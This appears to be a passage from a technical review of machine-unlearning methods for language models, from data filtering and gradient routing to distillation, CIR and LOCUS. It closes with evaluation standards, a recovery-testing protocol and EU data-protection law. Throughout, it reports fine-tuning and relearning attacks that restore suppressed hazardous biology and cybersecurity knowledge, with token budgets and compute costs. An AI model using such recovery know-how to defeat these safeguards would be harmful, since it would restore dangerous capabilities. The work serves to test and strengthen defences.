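Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The text was not about biological threats, so the model with circuit breaking must still have held most of the answers.

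These scores measure knowledge only if the questions can't be answered without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

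If the filter missed nothing, a filtered model is the reference model, and there is nothing in it to recover. Fine-tuning it on hazardous text measures how much training it takes to teach the material for the first time. This takes little compute, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than the compute, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

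Filtering has other limits. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. And it has to happen before training, so if Tammsoo asked next year for his birthplace to be deleted, the developer would have to train the model again.

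### Confining the knowledge during training

A developer can also train on the unwanted text but control which weights learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. The developer labels the training text and uses the labels to block some of the weight updates, so that the target knowledge collects in one region of the network. After training, the developer deletes that region.

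In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text, which had no firm label, updated all the weights.

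The toy layer that stores facts as a sum of terms shows why this helps. There, deleting Tammsoo's birthplace cleanly meant subtracting v₁u₁ᵀ from W, which took exact knowledge of both directions. With confined training, the layer consists of two separately stored parts,

$$W=W_{\text{core}}+W_{\text{module}},$$

and the term for the birthplace is in the second part from the start. The engineer sets that part to zero without knowing any directions. They may overlap with those of other facts as much as before, but this no longer matters, because deletion acts on the stored parts before the layer adds them up. General features such as "Tartu" or "novelist" stay in the core, as they would in a reference model.

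To test recovery, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

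Recovery therefore took seven times as much text with SGTM as with RMU. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker who needs 92 million tokens is using two thirds of that amount, which is close to repeating the original training. SGTM's small lead over the weaker filter means little, because SGTM also left the model slightly worse at everything else. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak on everything else, the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages.

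Masking has a clearer advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a Spanish label. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Masking probably does better because the reserved weights already handle Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too. Measurements of update size support this.

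### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The developer can delete each module or keep it for trusted users, so one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model. AE Studio, a software company, did the work with Anthropic.

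The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Without the module for a subject, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered text. Fine-tuning on the subject restored little of this performance, but it restored most of what an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed.

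The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1% of the text on each subject. That is a far weaker attack than the 92 million tokens in the SGTM experiment, and Roland and colleagues say it models a limited adversary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the basic idea as freezing the general weights while the model learns from, for example, virology text. But the separation was incomplete in the main experiment, where the general weights still learned from about half of those batches. A longer attack might recover the knowledge they retained.

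Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger ones resisted recovery better. They acknowledge that this is partly due to the test's design, because the attack stayed the same size while the training text grew. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the attack's half a million tokens equal about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on one subject, but only a five-hundredth of the largest model's. Resistance was also measured relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lack, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary.

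A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then uses LoRA to add each subject separately, did as well as GRAM in the main test. GRAM did better when half of the training text had no label. Without its modules, the GRAM model predicted the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. However, the missing labels were random, and a real classifier probably misses the same kinds of text consistently.

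*An off switch* says that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. It also says that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for either filtering or modules to separate.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. It adds new experts and lets only them learn from hazardous text, while the original experts train on general text without the new ones. The hazardous knowledge already in the original experts is supposed to decay, but this may take a very long time. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, networks quickly stopped producing the deleted rules but could still use them for orders of magnitude more training steps.

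### Rebuilding the model

None of this helps with a model that has already learned the material throughout its network. One remedy is distillation, which copies the model's behaviour into a new network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why behaviour alone is not enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-word probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained.

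When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Since all three gave nearly the same outputs beforehand, the difference in speed must come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. So even a perfect score on a test like TOFU's, which compares a model's outputs with those of a reference model, would not prove removal.

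A developer who needs unlearning has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned a model with standard methods and distilled the result into a new network with random weights. In the best cases, the new network resisted relearning nearly as well as one trained on filtered text. It learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't copy facts that never affect them. But if the unlearned model still favours "Tartu" in some of the text used for copying, the new one can learn to do the same. Consistent with this, distillation in an arithmetic task worked less well after RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems, than after a method that had left 1.3%.

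Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. UNDO, the cheaper version that Lee and colleagues propose, damages the unlearned model's weights θ instead of discarding them, and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original to give up. More damage made the model more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtered training with 60 to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar step, mixing the weights with random ones over many rounds. If each round keeps 90% of the weights, ten rounds leave about 35%.

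On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the gain was smaller. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight to three quarters of its size. Dividing by 0.75 would undo this, so the shrinking alone destroys no information, and any removal has to come from the repair. UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since the repair used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training set.

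These experiments suggest that robust unlearning may require a lot of compute. If the weights that hold a fact also serve many other purposes, removing the fact means rebuilding much of the network. The best evidence against this comes from methods that edit only a small part of what a model represents.

### Editing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, start from a side effect. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. A training step changes a layer's weights by

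$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,a^{\mathsf T},$$

where a is the layer's input activations and g is the gradient at its output. On another question, with activations a′, the change in output is proportional to a·a′. Most of a represents general things, such as the fact that the sentence is about a capital, so a·a′ is large for many other facts. Later training on any of those facts repairs the general part, and the forgotten fact returns with it.

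CIR removes the general part of the activations a and the gradients g before it computes the update. It finds the directions along which each varies most across the forget set, 24 for a and 36 for g, and projects them out, along with the average. The remainder is mostly specific to each fact. Sondej and Yang note that switching off individual entries of a works less well, and attribute this to superposition, in which each entry helps to represent several things.

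They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's attack, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. They report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. These ratios make the improvement look larger than it is, because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy.

A different team, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They also propose a related method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which changes the loss to ignore the main directions of variation. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's loss, which pushes the neurons' output away from its original direction.

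| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The original model scores 32.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing. After retraining, the model unlearned with RMU has 91% of that margin, compared with 37% for MLP breaking with CIR and 20% for the full combination. CIR contributes most of the improvement, and MCU helps little without it. The edit barely reduces general knowledge, which is surprising for one that takes little compute.

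Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. If the activations have variance σ² along some direction, then after T steps of relearning the share of the edit that relearning has undone is approximately

$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2T},$$

where c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has undone 99% of the edit along the first, it has undone only about 4.5% along the second. By this formula, however, 100 times as many steps would undo 99% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't actually do this, because the updates along minor directions average out across different texts.

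A more serious reason to doubt that CIR removes facts is that Deeb and Roger's test can miss a method that hides each fact separately, as they warned. CIR strips out whatever the facts share, so a model could pass the test either because CIR erased each fact or because it hid each one separately. Retraining the model on the facts themselves and comparing its learning speed with a reference model's would help distinguish these explanations.

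### Delay without removal

LOCUS, the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), is also meant to edit only what is specific to the target. It finds the parts of a model that matter most for hazardous questions by swapping activations between hazardous prompts and similar harmless ones. Within those parts, it projects out the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, except where these overlap with directions needed for ordinary tasks.

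On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent reached a similar score but kept only 87.4%. Results were similar on two models with about 4 billion parameters. When Das and Roy fine-tuned models that all started near 40%, the LOCUS model's score recovered more slowly than the others, which they describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

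This may be because LOCUS is designed to leave alone the part of the hazardous directions that lies within the space ordinary tasks use. They measured that part at between 19% and 32% of the directions' squared length. The score before the attack, 38.9%, was also well above chance, so much of the knowledge was still accessible.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to delay relearning. Many neurons have a gate, a smooth function that is nearly flat when its input is far below zero. The method pushes the inputs of selected gates into that flat region. At an input of −8, the slope is about 0.002, compared with about 1 for large positive inputs, so training on hazardous text sends almost no gradient through the gate. A model treated this way could learn the material more slowly than one that never knew it, even if the knowledge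 is still there. Someone with the weights could try to shift the gates back directly, much as Samanta and colleagues revived a silent output by restoring its bias. The effect may also be weaker with the Adam optimizer, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient.

Li, Zhu and colleagues' *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a "superposition-aware defense" that protects the neighbours of a deleted item. Without it, someone could damage what a model knows about one brand by requesting the deletion of others that resemble it internally. The paper counts two people or brands as superposed if their activations, after rescaling, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in any layer. That requires two nearly identical directions, whereas the overlaps in ordinary superposition can be slight. The defence repairs the neighbours and tries not to revive the deleted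 item but, despite the paper's title, it doesn't aim to make that item harder to recover.

### Representation or readout?

The studies used such different models and attacks that their results don't form a single ranking.

| Method | Parameters | Further training | Outcome | Tested by another team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | 305M tokens on the subject | Resisted throughout | Yes |
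| SGTM | 254 million | 92M tokens on the subject | Full recovery, as slow as with filtering | No |
| GRAM | 800 million | 0.5M tokens on the subject | About as resistant as filtering | No |
| Distillation into random weights | 100 million | 500 steps on the subject | Close to filtering at best | In small networks |
| CIR | 8 billion | Other facts from the subject | 37% of the margin over guessing | Yes |
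| CIR + MCU | 8 billion | Other facts from the subject | 20% of that margin | No |
| LOCUS | 4 to 8 billion | Short training on the subject | Delayed recovery | No |

A "no" in the last column applies only to the studies described here. The separate studies are not fully independent, because Alex Cloud co-authored the work on gradient routing, SGTM, GRAM and distillation. The evidence for filtering is stronger because O'Brien's team and Cloud's team reached similar conclusions with different models.

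The theory of sparse recovery suggests that an edit to what a layer represents should last longer than an edit to how later layers use it. RMU changes the activations themselves, yet it was among the quickest to reverse in both comparisons that included it. This seems to contradict the theory, but RMU mostly scrambles the activations that lead to the stored connection, so the toy layer's W would still contain v₁u₁ᵀ.

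The methods that held up best all affect the connection. Filtering never creates it, SGTM and GRAM delete the part of the network that holds most of it, and distillation doesn't copy it. CIR comes closest to subtracting the single term v₁u₁ᵀ, though it may only hide that term. The ranking therefore fits the theory if "representation" includes what is stored in the weights as well as what is visible in the activations, but it would fit a network without superposition equally well.

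These methods also differ in how much compute they use, how many weights they change and how early they intervene, so comparing them can't show why some resist recovery better. Lee and colleagues' output-matching experiment comes closest, because it held behaviour constant and varied only the network's starting weights. Ren and colleagues also cite *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which aims to make models resist tampering by constraining their weights during unlearning.

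## What should a test show before knowledge is called gone?

The teams that tested deeper removal each chose their own attack and measure of success. A developer who wants to claim that knowledge is gone needs a standard that a model can pass or fail. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides existing checks into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights. What a check compares the model with matters just as much. Four standards use different comparisons, and each gives the wrong result for some models.

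### Silence on a benchmark

The simplest standard requires only that the model do no better than guessing on questions about the target. A model with suppressed knowledge easily meets it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models often appeared to forget when judged by measures such as accuracy, but minimal fine-tuning quickly restored their original behaviour.

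A model that never learned the target can also fail the test, because it may guess Tartu from Tammsoo's surname. An engineer who keeps unlearning until the guess disappears will damage what the model knows about Estonian names.

Scores far below chance are suspicious too. A model that scores 5% on four-option questions must have some information about which option is right in order to avoid it, unless the right options share a superficial feature such as length. Unlearning should therefore aim for the score of a model that never learned the facts, which may be well above zero.

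### Likeness to a retrained model

A stricter standard compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the target. Training is partly random, so the comparison is between two distributions of models. Let U be the unlearned model, R the retrained one and W any set of possible models. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, use a definition called certified removal, which requires that for every W

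$$\Pr(U\in W)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(R\in W)+\delta ,$$

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, anything true of 20% of retrained models must be true of about 18% to 22% of unlearned ones.

W could be the set of models that answer "Tartu" after 100 steps of relearning. A certificate would therefore cover every attack on the weights, including those not yet invented, which no recovery experiment can do.

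Rényi unlearning is a close relative. It bounds an average of the ratio between the two distributions,

$$D_a(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{a}\right],\qquad a>1,$$

which is zero when P and Q are the same and weighs large ratios more heavily as a grows. In the version that Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study, the retrained model also passes through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to delete, before the comparison. A procedure that ignores its input and always returns the same useless model would satisfy this perfectly. Radić and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that a request to delete nothing must leave a model close to what it was.

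Most tests compare only outputs. TOFU's forget quality, for example, can be high because the test uses too few questions to detect a difference between the unlearned model and one trained without the forgotten data. A better test would show that the difference is smaller than a stated margin.

Two models can also give the same outputs but differ in ways that appear only after further training, as happened with Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* gives a proof that explains why. Suppose two models answer by multiplying a feature, "born in Tartu", by a weight in their last layer. In the unlearned model the feature is 1 for Tammsoo but the weight is 0, while in the retrained model both are 0. Neither model answers "Tartu". Training only the last layer for one step on another novelist from Tartu, for whom the feature is 1 in both models, raises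 the weight to 0.1 in both. The score for "Tartu" on Tammsoo's question becomes 0.1 in the unlearned model and stays 0 in the retrained one. According to the proof, two models that agree on a set of inputs will still agree after every such one-example step only if the features of each pair of inputs have the same dot product in both models.

### Unlike the retrained model, but with nothing to recover

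A model can differ from a retrained one because unlearning damaged it, even if none of the target knowledge survives. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* used eight methods to unlearn 20% of a small image classifier's training images, then trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3% and the original model 89.7%. The unlearned models scored between 75.5% and 89.7%, and those that lacked more of the retrained model's features tended to do worse. Their lower scores are not evidence that the network retained information from the deleted images.

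Unlearning also leaves traces in language models. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unlearned models from their answers or internal scores. It was right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten subject, and larger models were easier to detect. But Chen and colleagues compared unlearned models with the originals, and a model that had lost the knowledge would differ from its original too, so the traces don't show that knowledge survived. They would make a model fail the likeness standard only if a classifier could also tell it from a retrained model.

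For privacy, even a trace of the unlearned data can be harmful. Deepak et al. (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 unlearned models and could identify examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. Someone might learn that Tammsoo had asked for deletion, even if his birthplace was gone from the model.

Retraining meets every version of the likeness standard, but it doesn't always protect the deleted text. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on language models retrained from scratch without that text, which works when the attacker can also query the earlier model. Suppose the town in the deleted text is Tartu. The old model gave Tallinn a 40% probability and Tartu 30%, and the retrained one gives Tallinn 50% and Tartu 5%. An attacker with only the old model would guess Tallinn, but comparing the two models reveals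 Tartu, because its probability fell after the deletion.

### Measuring likeness with a game

Tu and colleagues turn the comparison with retraining into a game. A developer trains a model on a retain set and a forget set, unlearns the forget set, and holds out a test set the same size as the forget set. An attacker receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and must guess which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "forget set" when given forget-set examples and how often they do so when given test-set examples. Unlearning Quality is one minus the advantage of the best attacker.

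Chance differences between the forget set and the test set could distort the attacker's score. Suppose the forget set contains Tammsoo, the test set contains a novelist whose birthplace can't be guessed, and the attacker answers "forget set" whenever the model gets the birthplace right. If a retrained model, which never saw either profile, guesses Tartu from Tammsoo's surname, the attacker gets an advantage of 1. Tu and colleagues therefore play the game twice, swapping the sets the second time, and average the scores. The same attacker scores −1 in the second game, so its average is zero. They proved that retraining always gets a perfect score under this rule.

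They tested it on image classifiers.

| Method | Unlearning Quality |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.993 |
| SSD | 0.888 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 |
| SalUn | 0.689 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 |
| No unlearning at all | 0.587 |

The last row shows how weak the attacks were. If a model has forgotten nothing, a strong attacker should be able to tell its training images from new ones, which would bring the score close to zero. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this, and the scores are best read as upper limits. The game also tests whether someone can tell that an example was in the training data, not whether they can extract a fact. Exchanging the roles is still useful in tests of recovery because it removes differences in how easy the facts are to guess.

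### Why certificates are hard to give

A certificate requires a bound on the distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one, found without retraining. This is feasible if the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting one example moves that point slightly. An engineer can calculate roughly where it goes, bound the remaining error, and add enough random noise to the weights to hide that error. But the loss of a large network has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. Tu and colleagues noted that no algorithms with such certificates were known beyond convex models.

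Differential privacy offers a way round this. It adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, and a model trained this way satisfies certified removal before anyone unlearns anything. But the guarantee is only as good as ε. Tu and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage is at most

$$2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

When δ is close to zero, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, once ε is above about 1.1. The experiments used ε of 50, 150 and 600, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, although quality fell as ε rose, as expected.

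Certificates also cover only the influence of the listed examples, while the person who requested deletion may want the model to forget the fact itself. If an unlisted newspaper article also mentions Tammsoo's birthplace, a model retrained without the listed examples would still learn it from that article, and a model with a valid certificate may know it too.

A certificate describes a procedure, but outsiders see only the resulting weights. Training with or without a particular text can in principle produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't prove that a deletion took place. The developer could supply logs or a cryptographic proof that it ran the procedure, but might still keep a copy of the old model.

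### What a model must store to allow deletion

Radić and colleagues found an obstacle to forget-only unlearning that better algorithms can't remove. In this setting, the procedure receives the trained model and the examples to forget, but no retained data. Methods based on gradient ascent use this setup or something close to it.

A simplified version of their example is a program that learns only the earliest birth year in a list of novelists. The lists (1878, 1901, 1950) and (1878, 1934, 1950) both produce the model "1878". If the novelist born in 1878 asks for deletion, retraining would give 1901 for the first list and 1934 for the second. A forget-only procedure receives the same model and the same request either way, so it can't get both right.

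The model could avoid this by storing more than it needs for its ordinary task. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible values. For suitable data, the ordinary model carries 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) of information about the examples. Radić and colleagues proved that a model must carry at least 1,000 bits to allow exact deletion of up to 100 examples. They also proved that for some other learners, such as one that finds the widest gap between two classes, no useful forget-only procedure can meet any fixed Rényi bound on every dataset.

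These results concern the worst case, and Radić and colleagues leave open what the bounds would be for large networks, which may memorize enough for clean deletion anyway. If they do, an attacker might extract the same information that makes clean deletion possible. A developer can avoid this conflict by keeping the retained data, or training records, outside the released model.

### Bounded information about the target

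Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that nobody can audit a comparison with a retrained model that doesn't exist. Their standard, marginal unlearning, does without one. An auditor tosses a coin. On heads, the model receives an input from the retain set. On tails, it receives one from the full data, of which a share α belongs to the forget set. An observer sees only the output and guesses how the coin fell. The model passes if, for every set D of possible outputs,

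$$\left|\log\frac{\Pr(\text{tails}\mid\text{output in }D)}{\Pr(\text{heads}\mid\text{output in }D)}\right|\le\varepsilon ,$$

so that no output shifts the odds far from even. A separate condition requires good performance on the retain set.

Xu and Strohmer took the idea partly from psychology experiments in which people repeatedly suppress a memory until it becomes harder to retrieve. The memory may still exist, and a model that meets the standard may likewise still hold the knowledge. For example, a model that now answers "Pärnu" to every question about Tammsoo's birthplace could pass if Pärnu is an equally common answer for other novelists, even if the model's activations still encode Tartu. The framework also lets an auditor examine internal representations, but the main definition covers outputs.

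The definition can also be too strict. A model that never saw Tammsoo's profile may begin its reply "Kaarel Tammsoo was born in" because his name is in the question. That output occurs only on tails, so the odds become infinite and the model fails.

Xu and Strohmer offer a milder version that limits the mutual information between output and coin, averaged over all outputs. The risk is that almost any model passes. When TOFU's task is to forget two authors out of 200, α is 1%. Even if the model outputs everything about those two and never outputs anything similar about the others, the observer guesses the coin correctly only 50.5% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.0035 (in natural units), so a model that had forgotten nothing would pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

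Deeb and Roger's condition puts the bound on the weights instead of the outputs. That rules out hidden copies, but testing it would require repeating the whole training with different birthplaces.

### Recovery no cheaper than from a reference model

The definition of recoverable knowledge leads to a standard based on cost. Let c_M(q) be the lowest cost at which any permitted procedure gets model M to answer a share q of the held-out facts. An unlearned model M passes if

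$$c_M(q)\;\ge\;c_R(q)$$

for every q above the reference model R's initial score. An attacker then gains nothing by starting from M. A model that babbles about Tammsoo can pass this test if it has truly lost his birthplace, and a model that is merely silent should fail.

Whether knowledge counts as gone depends on which recovery procedures the tester allows. If the tester allows only fine-tuning, a model can pass just because it learns slowly, as with gradient sealing or the lowest-level rules in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments. The tester therefore has to try several kinds of procedure and judge by the one that recovers the knowledge with the least effort.

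A poorly chosen reference also causes errors. If R is a weaker model in general, M may relearn faster only because it learns better, and so fail the test even though it has kept none of the knowledge.

Of the four standards, the effort needed to recover knowledge is the most useful for deciding whether that knowledge is recoverable. Silence and output likeness don't measure recoverability, however carefully testers apply them, and no useful certificates are available for large networks. Recovery effort is an incomplete measure, but testers can improve it by adding procedures to the test.

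### A protocol

Put together, the experiments on probes, prompts, quantization and relearning suggest the following test.

1. **State the access and the budget in advance.** Say whether the attacker has prompts only, the activations, the weights or a copy of the old model, and how many tokens, training steps and attempts they get.
2. **Split the target facts into three groups.** Train on one, use another to choose the settings, and test on the last only once. Otherwise the best of many runs will look like recovery. Drop any fact that someone could infer from the others.
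3. **Give the reference model and the original model the same treatment.** Choose the settings separately for each, because a learning rate that suits the unlearned model may handicap the reference.
4. **Use several kinds of procedure.** These should include reworded and translated prompts, linear and non-linear decoders, and fine-tuning on other target facts, on related text and on unrelated text. Train decoders on different facts from those in the test.
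5. **Report recovery against effort.** One score after one amount of training hides how quickly it came.
6. **Repeat the test after quantization**, at 4 bits as well as 8, and for the reference model too.

The effort of relearning matters because final scores can be identical. In Shilov and colleagues' relearning experiment, the models reached the same final scores and differed only in how much text they needed. What remained after RMU let an attacker use at least 72 million fewer tokens than they would need starting from a filtered model.

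### The protocol in numbers

Suppose a model answers 70% of the held-out questions before unlearning and 27% afterwards. Relearning on other facts then raises its score to 62%, while the same training leaves the original model at 70%. Without a reference model, a tester might report that relearning recovered 35 of the 43 lost points, or 81%.

The reference model changes this figure. If it ends at 33% after the same training, the recovered share is

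$$\frac{62-33}{70-33}=\frac{29}{37}\approx 78\%.$$

If it ends at 58%, the share is

$$\frac{62-58}{70-58}=\frac{4}{12}\approx 33\%.$$

In the second case the training itself taught most of what the questions ask, or showed the models how to guess.

The 33% is also far less certain. If there are 300 questions and the two models' errors are unrelated, each difference has a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points. A difference of 29 points is clearly real, but one of 4 points could easily be due to chance. To distinguish a 4-point difference from chance, the tester would need about 1,150 questions or a test on which the reference model does worse.

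Failed attempts need the same care. If a procedure fails in 300 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05 .$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of recovering the knowledge per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, although they would still have to recognise the right answer. A test's upper bound on that chance holds only for the procedure the tester tried. The attempts must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question to one model may all fail for the same reason.

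### When there is no reference model

For most large models, nobody has trained a second copy without the target material. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli note that evaluations often depend on expensive retraining. The benchmark they use, SVELA, may allow a cheaper comparison because it covers people and facts that a model has retained, forgotten or never learned.

A tester could use never-learned facts as the control within a single model. After relearning, they would ask the model about novelists it was made to forget and about invented novelists whose birthplaces are equally easy to guess. If it gets 62% of birthplaces right for the forgotten novelists and 33% for the invented ones, the weights must have held some information about the forgotten ones. It is hard to make the two groups equally guessable, because other texts contain indirect clues about real people.

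Planted facts avoid that difficulty. Before pretraining, a developer invents several hundred people and includes a random half of them in the training text. Random selection makes the two halves alike, and a second, smaller training run with the halves swapped would provide a further check, as in Tu and colleagues' game. But the result applies only to facts that resemble the planted ones, because a birthplace that appears in three documents may be much easier to remove than one that appears in thousands.

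Small filtered models, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, can serve as references for unlearned models of the same size. Whether the results carry over to much larger models is uncertain. Tu and colleagues found that their ranking of methods stayed the same across datasets and architectures, but they tested only image classifiers. Chen and colleagues found that traces of unlearning were easier to detect in larger language models, so at least some effects of unlearning change with size.

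Another possible reference is a model from before the target became public, though it will differ in many other ways. With any substitute, the tester should report the recovered share as a range. In the example, that share fell from 78% to 33% when the reference ended at 58% instead of 33%.

### Hazardous knowledge

For hazardous knowledge, a test can average over a whole domain. It should have a large budget, since someone who wants to do harm may have money, time and the model's weights.

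A model can pass the test and still be unsafe, because both it and the reference model may be able to work out a dangerous procedure from general biology. Testers therefore need to report what the model can do after the attack and how far it exceeds the reference. They also need to report the resources the attack used in terms an attacker would recognise, such as hours of computing and the price of the training text.

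### Personal data

A test for personal data must judge each person's record separately instead of averaging across records. In Europe, the closest thing to an official test is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted it in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

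The EDPB opinion addresses when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside data protection law. It does not set a test for whether a developer has met one person's request for deletion, but the two questions overlap. The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. For the model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

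Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. The factors include the training data and procedure, how the developer releases the model, the extra information an attacker might have, the cost and time of getting it, and current and future technology. These factors correspond closely to a class of procedures and a recovery budget. The EDPB also says the evaluation should consider direct access to the model, even if the developer has taken measures to reduce leaks. A developer who has published the weights could therefore hardly rely on suppression that a few dozen training steps undo.

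The test is demanding because it applies to "any person". Suppose a developer trained a model on data about a million people, tested 300 of them chosen at random, and recovered nothing. That result would still be compatible with a leak rate of about 1%, or 10,000 people. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but a random sample of this size would be weak evidence.

The legal test also differs from the cost standard because it depends on how likely someone is to obtain the data, not on a comparison with a reference model. The EDPB notes that people may also extract inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically. If an unlearned model guesses Tartu from Tammsoo's surname, comparing it with a reference model can show that the answer is a guess, but not whether the law should treat that guess as information about him.

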